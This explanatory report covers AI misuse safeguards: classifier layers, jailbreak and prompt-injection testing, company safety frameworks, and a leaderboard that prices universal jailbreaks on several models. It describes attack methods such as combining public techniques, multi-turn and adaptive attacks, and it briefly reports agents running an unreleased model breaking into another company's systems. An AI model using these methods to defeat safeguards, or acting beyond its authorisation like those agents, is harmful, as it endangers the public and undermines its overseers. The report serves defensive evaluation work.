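# Deploying AI safeguards that test poorly against attack

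## What safeguard layers are and how they are attacked

A large language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to write text, including computer code. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to these models as chatbots and, increasingly, as agents, which can browse the web, edit files and send messages for users. Much of what the models can do is useful for both good and harm. For example, helping someone secure a hospital's network is similar to helping someone break into it. Developers therefore add safeguards before releasing a model. A safeguard layer is one component of this protection. Some layers are part of the model itself, such as training that makes it refuse certain requests. Others are classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that label a request, a response or the model's internal activity as allowed or not.

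Every layer fails some of the time, so developers stack several, an approach security engineers call defence in depth. An attacker then has to get past all of them. The protection this gives depends on whether the layers fail on the same inputs, which depends in turn on what information each layer can use.

### The path of one request

Suppose a user pastes the source code of server software into a chatbot and asks it to find security flaws. The user may maintain that software or may want to break into machines that run it, and the wording of the request can be identical in both cases.

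Account checks come first. They look at the user rather than the text, and cover whether the developer has approved the account for sensitive work and whether it has drawn attention before. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the safeguards around the company's GPT-6 Astra model, says that higher-risk accounts get a model that refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests, and that only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work at first. Such checks do little against an attacker who has taken over a trusted customer's account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on capabilities, tests and safeguards published with the model, includes such takeovers among the threats it plans for.

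An input classifier then reads the request before the user sees any answer, and can block or divert it. With Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, a blocked cybersecurity request goes to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and the user gets a notice, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). This stage is limited because the classifier has only the request to judge, while the harm is usually in the answer.

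If the request passes, the model itself may still decline it. Developers train the model on thousands of requests it should not answer so that it learns to recognise similar ones. *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Spokesman-Review, calls this method only partly effective. The model can use the whole conversation and, unlike a simple block, can answer the safe part of a question and leave out the rest. On OpenAI's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another layer would still have to stop the roughly one in twelve requests that Astra did not refuse.

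At every step of writing an answer, the model produces long lists of numbers that make up its internal activity. A linear probe is a classifier that uses a weighted sum of those numbers to score the exchange for harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe of this kind at Anthropic. The model has to compute the numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation and can run on all traffic. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier that uses more computation, and doesn't refuse anything on its own. The probe's scores also agree less closely with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agree with each other, so combining a probe with a text classifier catches attacks that either would miss.

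An output classifier checks the answer as it appears, a fragment of a word at a time, and can stop it midway, but it cannot take back what the user has already read. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced Anthropic's classifiers of that name, including an output classifier that evaluated the answer without the question. That classifier could miss harmful answers that look innocent without the question. Cunningham and colleagues partly fixed this with a classifier that evaluates the question and answer together.

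The last layer is review after the conversation has ended. Programs and staff go through the logs and can compare many conversations at once. A request to find flaws in one piece of software means little by itself, but it would be more suspicious as one of forty aimed at different companies' systems. OpenAI warns that a user can combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products into something harmful. Layers that judge one exchange at a time are poorly suited to detecting this. Reviewers can ban the account and turn what they find into training examples for the classifiers, but they can't stop an answer that has already gone out. Experts in a New York Times report reprinted by The Spokesman-Review point out that reviewers also face an enormous volume of activity and do not want to shut out legitimate customers.

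Developers group these layers differently. OpenAI lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection. In a later post on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic lists access controls, safety training and offline monitoring alongside its classifiers. The layers can also overlap more in practice than in the example, since a probe and an output classifier can both run while the model is writing.

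### Misses and false alarms

A classifier's false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it blocks. The counts below are invented for a service that receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful, but the rates resemble published ones. Sharma and colleagues' system refused over 95% of the jailbreak attempts they had kept out of its training, and Cunningham and colleagues' later system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

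| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 500 | 999,400 | 999,900 |

The false negative rate here is 5 in 100, or 5%, and the false positive rate is 500 in 999,900, or about 0.05%. Because harmful requests are so rare, about five of every six blocked requests are still benign. A stricter classifier misses fewer harmful requests but raises more false alarms. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign. It calls this band the safety margin, and it made the band much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The false alarms affect people doing routine programming and defensive security work.

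The classifier in the table labels 99.95% of all requests correctly, but that figure is almost no guide to how it will perform against someone trying to beat it. A classifier learns from examples where to draw the line between harmful and harmless. It is reliable for inputs that resemble those examples, so an attacker looks for inputs that don't. The same request can be worded in endless ways, and the attacker learns something from each refusal about which wordings to drop. Suppose that one wording gets through and that all 100 harmful requests now use it. The top row becomes 0 blocked and 100 let through, a false negative rate of 100%. The bottom row doesn't change, and overall accuracy falls only from 99.95% to 99.94%.

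Making the classifier stricter is of limited help. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked four classifiers that screen for hostile instructions, and much of the text that got through did not look hostile. To catch it, the classifiers would also have had to block a lot of ordinary text.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In the example so far, the person typing is the one who may mean harm. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a system so that it gives output its safeguards should have blocked, and it sets the user against the developer. In a prompt injection the user is the victim. Somebody else hides hostile instructions in content that the AI system reads while working for the user, perhaps a web page or an incoming email. Nasr and colleagues draw the line by who gets hurt: jailbreaks mostly seek content that is dangerous to the public, while prompt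 injections harm particular users, for instance by making an agent send out private data or delete files. (OpenAI uses the term more widely. Its system card also counts as "direct" prompt injection a user's attempt to override the developer's instructions, and calls the third-party kind "indirect".)

Safeguards against malicious users do not always work against prompt injection. The user is a customer in good standing, so an account check finds no problem and a ban would punish the wrong person. The planted text may ask for something ordinary, such as forwarding a document, which is harmful only because the user never wanted it. A classifier that looks for weapons chemistry would not flag that request. The safeguard needs to establish whether the instruction came from someone entitled to give it, and text on a page does not reliably show this. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection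 Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) attributes the weakness of existing defences partly to the fact that they judge each piece of incoming content separately and do not enforce a match between the agent's actions and the user's task.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks also differ in scope, from narrow ones that unlock one behaviour to universal ones that work on most harmful requests in a whole domain, such as chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks because they were most worried about a non-expert with a long and difficult project. Such a person needs detailed help at many steps and cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, so a jailbreak that works on one question and fails on the next is of limited use.

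Testers differ on how many questions a jailbreak must get answered to count as universal. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on the vast majority of queries in a domain, and their main test required answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Cunningham and colleagues used eight questions. They recorded a "high-risk vulnerability" when an attack got answers to more than five, and called an attack "universal" only if it got answers to all eight. A developer can therefore truthfully report that nobody found a universal jailbreak, even if one attack got answers to six of the eight questions. Anthropic has since proposed grading breadth on a scale, which seems more honest because there is no natural cutoff between narrow and universal.

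Anthropic also separates out minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the safety margin and so unlock things that were probably harmless to begin with.

Whether a narrow jailbreak matters depends on the type of harm. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI is less concerned about a single output that gets past one layer, because it hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. A single output can matter more in cybersecurity. Anthropic's proposal allows for one severe enough to require a response by itself, such as one revealing a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even if the jailbreak technique is narrow or unreliable.

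### Static and adaptive tests

A static test runs a fixed set of attacks, while in an adaptive test the attacker changes the attack in response to the safeguard. OpenAI ran both on Astra. The static test used prompts that automated attackers had written to defeat earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training data. In the adaptive test, attackers adjusted their prompts to the model's replies over several turns, and OpenAI counted the model as successful only if it withstood all *n* attempts the attacker was allowed. Both tests targeted the model without its production classifiers, so the results describe only one layer of the system.

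Static tests are easy to run, and a developer can repeat them on every new version to make sure that old vulnerabilities stay fixed. But they can be badly misleading about how a defence will perform against an attacker who adapts to it. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked goals, that produce the forbidden result. Nasr and colleagues, a group that included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero in their original tests, but under adaptive attack the rate rose above 90% for most of them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* found a smaller gap. On one small model, the strongest static attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the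 strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. On another model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

Three defences appear in both papers. They let through at most 50% of adaptive attacks in the newer paper and between 71% and 96% in the older one. The underlying models and test tasks differed, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. The attackers also differed, and the result of an adaptive test always depends on the attacker as well as the safeguard. Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power and in some tests gave the attacker the classifier's own confidence scores, which users would not normally see. They set out to learn whether the defences could be broken and did not determine what resources that would take.

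### The decision that remains

Developers and outside researchers largely agree that no current safeguard is fully robust. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any AI model impervious to jailbreaks. Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the New York Times that determined people can get past the guardrails, "sometimes without significant effort". Fredrikson runs a company that sells AI security, so he has some interest in the claim, but Anthropic makes it against its commercial interest. They disagree about how much a stack of imperfect layers is worth. Anthropic holds that its layers together make Fable 5 very difficult to misuse, whereas Nasr and colleagues still got through when they combined several detectors, and say such filters are mainly useful for stopping unskilled or opportunistic attackers. A developer who waited for a safeguard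 that nobody could beat would, on present knowledge, never release a capable model. Developers therefore have to decide how much weakness to accept, in which layer and against which harm, and what else has to be in place when that layer fails.

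## Setting what a safeguard must stop, and how reliably

OpenAI reported that Astra had a 91.5% refusal rate on its cybersecurity jailbreak tests but gave no pass mark, so an outsider cannot tell whether that rate is good enough. A rate of 80% would also have been a clear improvement on the previous model.

Without a requirement written in advance, a developer can call almost any result good enough. If red-teamers break a classifier after 40 hours, the developer can say that few criminals would keep trying that long. If an attack gets answers to six of eight test questions, the developer can say that a real plot would need all eight. Either argument may be correct. But a company with a finished model and a launch date has an incentive to accept such arguments, and nobody can check whether it would have accepted them a month earlier. Writing the requirement first leaves a record if the developer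 later changes its mind, though the requirement may still be the wrong one.

### The parts of a requirement

Consider a hypothetical requirement for a chatbot that is good at finding software flaws. A professional penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems) gets two weeks and $20,000. Using only the public product, the tester tries to obtain working exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in) for 50 widely used pieces of software. If the tester succeeds more than once, the developer delays the general release.

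To set what a safeguard must stop, and how reliably, the developer specifies the attacker's skill and budget, the harm at issue, the behaviour to block, the number of failures it will accept and the result that would stop the release. If the developer leaves any of these open, it can decide that point later in its own favour.

Who a safeguard must stop can matter more than how often it fails. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets out two levels of chemical and biological danger. At the lower level, the model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known types of weapon. At the higher level, it can stand in for one of the few hundred specialists that a team would otherwise need to recruit to develop a new weapon. Anthropic's example is a team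 with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and the policy recommends safeguards at this level that make even such a team unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. A classifier that is adequate at the lower level could therefore be inadequate at the higher one.

Companies have given less thought to skilled attackers in cybersecurity. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, found that company thresholds mostly concern low-skilled attackers and generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced groups, although these may be able to do the most harm. The attacker may also be the model itself. For Astra, OpenAI also requires safeguards that rapidly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes without authorisation, even when the user is honest.

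Developers decide which behaviours to block through threat modelling, which means working out how a particular attacker could cause a particular harm. The Frontier Model Forum describes starting from the worst outcomes, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, and listing the steps an attacker would have to complete. Safeguards should concentrate on the bottlenecks, the steps where attackers tend to get stuck and help from a model would make the most difference. When Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards in 2025, it reasoned that someone seeking weapons guidance would probably need a jailbreak, and focused on universal jailbreaks as the most worrying kind.

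The developer then has to say how much failure it will accept. A maximum failure rate means little unless the requirement also specifies which requests count and how many attempts the attacker gets. The developer can instead set a minimum amount of effort needed to get past the safeguards. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a 2025 post by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes how this could work. Red-teamers estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer combines this estimate with evidence about the model's capabilities and the likely attackers in an "uplift model", which calculates how far that much effort would deter real misuse. The developer can then work backwards from the level of risk it accepts to the minimum effort it should require. The result is more relevant to the release decision than a refusal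 rate, but it relies on some rough guesses about how many people would try and how soon they would give up.

Finally, the requirement needs a condition under which release stops. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. AISI's version continues to apply after launch. The developer keeps measuring the risk, such as by paying outsiders to report jailbreaks, and strengthens the safeguards or changes the deployment if the risk becomes unacceptable.

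### Claude Fable 5's four categories

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed list of what its cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5 should block. The list sorts requests into four categories by how much they help attackers compared with defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment | An answer that gets through is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all | A failure |
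| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block for now | A failure |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, block a large fraction as a precaution | At most a minor jailbreak |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow | The correct result |

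The last column is inferred from Anthropic's descriptions of the categories. It matters because a tester who counts every answer as a failure will get a very different result from one who counts only the top two rows.

Suppose a user gets past the classifiers and Fable 5 identifies a flaw in a mail server. If other widely available models can find the same flaw, the answer is low-risk. It may still fall within the safety margin, but the attacker has gained very little. If no other widely available model can find the flaw, the same answer is a high-risk failure. If the maintainers had already identified the flaw and asked for help fixing it, the answer would be benign. An answer that also supplied a working exploit would be high-risk, and building the exploit into ransomware would make it prohibited.

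A tester grading the answer therefore also has to know what other models could do on that date. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. It would rate a jailbreak as serious if it got a model to find Log4Shell when no other tool could. The same jailbreak would not help an attacker today, since every scanner detects the flaw.

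For new flaws, the boundary could move within months. AISI found that two recent models whose weights anyone can download performed about as well on its cybersecurity tests as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A developer that reuses last year's test questions may therefore count failures that no longer matter. When a competitor releases a capable model with weak safeguards, more of what Fable 5 can do also moves into the low-risk category, even though Fable 5 hasn't changed.

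The high-risk category also depends on who is asking. Penetration testers do the same things as criminals, but with the permission of the system's owner, and a classifier cannot detect that permission. Anthropic blocks these requests until it can better limit access to people it knows are legitimate. With such controls, giving an exploit to an approved tester would no longer count as a failure of the safeguard.

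Some of the classifications are debatable. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use techniques for evading detection and copying data out of a network, but it prohibits both because they are common in real attacks and can do great harm. The list excludes, among other things, fraud that involves no hacking and getting the model to reveal its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), which Anthropic publishes itself.

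The categories specify which behaviours to block, but not how often a miss is tolerable. Anthropic intends to block all prohibited requests, but this can only be an aim because no current safeguard is fully robust.

### What the company frameworks demand

Company frameworks tend to be more precise about when a model becomes dangerous than about how well its safeguards must then work. OpenAI's is a good example. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's process for managing capabilities that could cause severe harm, and it defines two levels for cybersecurity:

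- **High**: the model removes existing bottlenecks to carrying out cyberattacks on a large scale. It can do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in real attacks.
- **Critical**: the model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them, without human help. Alternatively, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

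OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and in September it designated Astra as its first Critical model. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer running the browser. The Critical level requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, because a model this capable could do damage while still inside the company.

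The wording for the safeguards themselves is much looser. OpenAI released Astra on the basis that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what that phrase means in practice. For Astra, it said that safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems or carrying out complete attacks on such targets. This is fairly specific about the harm, but "robustly" could mean withstanding attack for an afternoon or for a year.

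According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may also adjust the requirement if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided overall risk does not rise. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after agents running an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

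Anthropic used to require safeguards that were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". The current version of its policy, in force since July 2026, instead calls for a "strong argument" that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model, and sets no maximum failure rate. For the lower level of chemical and biological danger, Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its original Constitutional Classifiers, which gives later systems a baseline for comparison. It also plans to improve its own red-teaming until it is better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. But the policy's table of dangerous capabilities has no row for cyberattacks, so none of these standards was written for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers.

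Google DeepMind's threshold covers a model that helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Meta's describes outcomes, such as a model breaking, without human help, into a company-sized network protected by good security practice. Neither threshold specifies how well a safeguard must work. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework leaves that to a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, which an internal governance body must find adequate. Meta's February 2025 framework calls for protections that reduce a high-risk model to "moderate" risk before release.

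xAI was the exception. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 set a number: the deployed system should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. An outsider who had the queries could check this, which isn't possible with "sufficiently minimize" or "moderate".

Company frameworks began as voluntary commitments, but they increasingly have legal weight. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed twelve of them, note that new laws build them into reporting requirements. If a company's framework is vague, a law that holds the company to it is hard to enforce.

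### The AISI procedure and the EU code

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) sets out a five-step procedure that starts with writing the requirement. AISI has not announced a later version.

1. The developer turns its policies into requirements for the safeguards. "Users may not use the model for cyberattacks" is a rule for users. The corresponding requirement is that the safeguards must prevent users from using the model for cyberattacks. AISI advises adding which attackers the developer has in mind and what it assumes about them.
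2. The developer lists its safeguards. Some stop a user who has access from getting harmful output, others keep attackers from getting access at all, and a third group keeps the first two working over time.
3. It collects evidence that the safeguards work, from red teaming, fixed test sets and automated attacks. Outside organisations should either gather some of this evidence or assess it.
4. It plans regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks can defeat safeguards that were adequate at launch.
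5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on meeting them. AISI suggests showing this justification to third parties and publishing a version of it, with redactions if necessary.

The order of the steps makes it harder to adjust the requirement to match the result. But the procedure doesn't include a threshold for how strict the requirement must be, so a developer could follow all five steps with a very weak one. AISI tried to supply a threshold in its later work on attacker effort and uplift, published in May 2025.

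The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 has a similar gap, because it doesn't set a pass mark for safeguards. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, it requires protections that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking or fine-tuning (further training, which can remove a model's refusals). What counts as sufficient depends partly on how the company releases the model. Signatories must also test their protections under attack, and test them more thoroughly the more their case for release relies on them. Each company defines the level of risk it will accept and must justify that choice.

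### Fixed numbers or judgement

The argument for a numerical threshold is that a safeguard can fail it even when the developer would prefer to think the safeguard works. xAI's system, for example, fails if it answers 2 in 20 restricted queries.

That bar depends too heavily on the test queries. If they are plainly worded, a good score is weak evidence that the safeguard will stop an attacker who rewords them. The developer could also train the model on similar queries, which would raise the score much more than it improved the protection. The same rate can't suit every harm, because a single leaked answer can matter more in cybersecurity than in a long weapons project.

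Some of Anthropic's fixed rules have worked poorly, although they governed tests of its models' capabilities rather than of its safeguards. In an October 2024 review that Anthropic (2026) still publishes with the policy, the company reported finishing one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline and said the extra days had improved the results. It extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Another rule required a sixfold buffer between the models tested and the danger threshold, but Anthropic's methods couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence. The company also concluded that tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warrants. These points are reasonable, but Anthropic made them while explaining why it had relaxed its own rules.

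The objection to relying on judgement is that developers assess their own work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the policy's fundamental design principle. Under that policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying it out, ultimately decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The policy requires outside review of the assessment only in limited cases, such as when a model can automate AI research and the public report leaves out important information. A separate outside review, roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. Anthropic accepts that companies may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and says that in the long run third parties should probably decide which arguments are adequate. The Frontier Model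 Forum finds that words like "significant" and "meaningful" in capability thresholds also make it hard to compare companies.

Much of the objection to numerical requirements is an objection to fixed tests. A developer can commit in advance to an attacker's skill, budget and goal without fixing the prompts, and then let red-teamers attack however they like. Training on known prompts helps much less against such a test, and the developer can still fail it, particularly if someone outside the company decides whether the attack succeeded. The developer does have to specify whose effort the requirement measures, because an attack that takes an expert 40 hours to discover may take anyone else ten minutes to copy once it is public. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks scores the two separately for that reason.

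## Testing a safeguard against people trying to beat it

If a requirement specifies an attacker's skill, budget and goal, someone has to play that attacker. Testers do this in several ways, from sending a prepared list of prompts to paying strangers for each jailbreak they report, and the same safeguard can do well in one test and badly in another. The GovAI report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. Tests generally provide stronger evidence, but cost more, when testers have more freedom to adapt.

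### Fixed attack sets

The cheapest test is to send a model a prepared list of harmful requests and count how many it answers. Scale Labs' *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard used 1,000 prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers, and ranked models by the number of violations. Writing such prompts takes skilled work, but testing each new model after that only requires generating and grading 1,000 answers.

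The score measures little beyond how a model handles those 1,000 prompts, particularly if developers have trained on them. Scale Labs retired this leaderboard in January 2025. On another leaderboard, FORTRESS, it keeps some prompts private to limit such training. It also reports how often each model refuses harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect risk score.

Testers can learn more from a fixed set by comparing a model's behaviour with and without jailbreaks. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, does this in its AILuminate Jailbreak benchmark. It calls the drop in a model's safety score from ordinary use to attack the "Resilience Gap". None of the 39 models it tested scored as well under attack as in ordinary use. The gap alone is a poor guide to which model is safer. Suppose one model handles 95% of hazardous requests safely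 in ordinary use and 80% under attack, while another manages 70% and 65%. The second model's gap is 5 points rather than 15, but it is less safe both in ordinary use and under attack.

Many fixed sets also stop after a single message, although an attacker who gets a refusal can continue the conversation. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco's researchers tested 15 closed models with roughly 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 attacks spread over several turns. With multiple turns, the attack success rate rose from about 18% to 73% on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from the low single digits to nearly 25% on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and from the low single digits to between 11% and 16% on Anthropic's models. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest multi-turn rate, about 8%. A customer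 who chose a model by its single-prompt score could therefore have rejected the one that best resisted multi-turn attacks.

Nasr and colleagues found that published defences with excellent results on fixed sets mostly failed once the attacker could adapt.

### Combining public techniques

Jailbreaks often combine several known techniques in one prompt, so a tester can collect the techniques and have a program combine them. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, used this method for the most detailed public comparison of misuse safeguards so far. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) started with 67 techniques, most of them from published papers, code repositories and online forums. They adapted the techniques rather than copying prompts word for word, because developers tend to patch the exact prompts that are widely shared.

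The techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations, far too many to run, so the team drew 1,000 at random and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They sent all 1,500 to Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 in July 2026, though the Gemini tests began at the end of June. The models ran on their developers' own servers, so the tests included any filters the developers had placed around them.

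The team used 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical, each reviewed by two outside experts, and half stated a harmful aim more openly. To avoid the expense of running every combination on every request, the team screened them in stages. To advance in a domain, a combination had to get usable answers to at least 4 of 8 requests, and then to at least 12 of 24 new ones. Those that passed both stages were run on all 72. Timm and colleagues counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72, or three-quarters. This threshold is looser than the all-eight rule in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ tests.

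| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations | Total | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Yet the expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses, only with more success. Across the two weaker models and five domains, the success rates of random and expert-guided attacks closely tracked each other (a rank correlation of 0.93). For these two models, random search was therefore a good way to find the weaknesses, although it greatly understated how easily a skilled person could exploit them.

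The team also found no universal jailbreaks on the previous Claude and GPT models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Grok didn't improve steadily from one version to the next. In biology, the expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four domains they produced at least as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3.

Without a jailbreak, every model in FAR.AI's test refused almost every chemistry and explosives request. A developer that tested only plainly worded requests in those domains could therefore meet xAI's 1-in-20 limit with a model that hundreds of simple combinations can break.

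#### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 for Grok is the money spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, so the whole search cost about $3,700. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and some of the 63 may be minor variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for an attacker who takes combinations one at a time, screens each on 8 requests and confirms the promising ones on 103. Roughly:

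expected cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried before one works × attempts per combination

The estimate goes up if the successful combinations are near-duplicates. By this formula, a universal jailbreak on Grok costs between $102 and $206 in the four domains where random search found any, and one on Gemini costs between $307 and $581. An attacker who skipped the screening would pay up to $954 on Grok and about $6,200 on Gemini. The method of calculation can change a figure by nearly a factor of ten. For Grok's cyber domain, the formula gives $206, while FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24.

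For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the $14,200 is a statistical lower bound on the expected cost of finding a jailbreak. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, a tester can be 95% confident that no more than about 3 in 1,000 of all combinations do, and the bound is the expected cost at that share. Many jailbreaks could still be undiscovered. Even if the share were only 1 in 10,000, more than 10,000 combinations would work, though an attacker would expect to pay more to find the first one.

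FAR.AI's main claim is that the cost of breaking the models varies by more than a hundredfold. That figure comes from comparing the simple average for Grok with a bound from the stricter formula. Under the stricter formula alone, the bound is still 69 to 139 times Grok's cost, depending on the domain, and the ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting the team tried. All these costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

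#### The Minimal Standard

Along with the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under version 1.0, no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the listed kinds should reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues chose this standard because it is hard to say how much security is enough, but much easier to say that developers should have the defences their competitors already use against attacks anyone can find.

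The standard is a minimum, and failing it is more informative than passing it. If a model fails, an attacker can break it with accessible techniques that other companies have managed to stop. If it passes, it has withstood a sample of fairly simple attacks in five domains. The sample included no attacks that adapt to the model's replies, although Timm and colleagues expect such attacks to be particularly effective against the most robust models. The team also did not test agents that browse the web or run code.

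FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. This would work well for excluding the weakest products, but meeting the standard would not show that a model is safe enough to release, because the standard compares a developer with its competitors and doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk.

Some security specialists object to ranking AI systems in this way at all. Schneier on Security's *On AI Security* (2026) quotes a report arguing that nobody can secure an AI system by maximising a benchmark score. The report compares AI with ordinary software, where security engineers moved over 30 years from testing products from the outside to assessing how companies build them. This is a good reason not to treat a zero on the leaderboard as proof that a system is secure. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the 448 jailbreaks on Grok, which exist whatever one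 thinks of benchmarks.

### Automated search

In an automated search, a program sends a prompt, revises it based on the reply and tries again. The tester learns whether the program can find a jailbreak within a given number of attempts. OpenAI, for instance, has used automated red teaming on GPT-5.6.

Timm and colleagues judged the search feasible for a handful of requests but too resource-intensive to repeat across all their combinations and requests, so they left it out. A developer can limit the work by searching only for a few of the most dangerous behaviours. It can then run the same program with the same budget after each update, which is hard to do with human testers.

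A program that searches for attacks can only make the kinds of changes its designers built into it, and it needs a way to measure how close each failed attempt came to succeeding. If it finds no successful attack, the safeguard may be strong or the search may be poor, so the developer should first check that the program can beat a safeguard with known weaknesses.

### Expert red teaming

People can notice an odd reply, form a theory about what caused it and try something that no program would have generated. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) measures how long experts take to break safeguards. A red-teamer needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one model, and more than seven hours, over 40 times as long, on another released six months later. The two attacks worked about equally well, on 98% and 89% of requests.

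A developer can compare these times directly with a minimum-effort requirement. But the 40-fold difference comes from only two models in one of the best-defended domains. Testers spent the 10 minutes finding and applying a vulnerability that was already public, while the seven hours included inventing a new attack. Much of the difference may therefore depend on whether the developer had fixed a known weakness.

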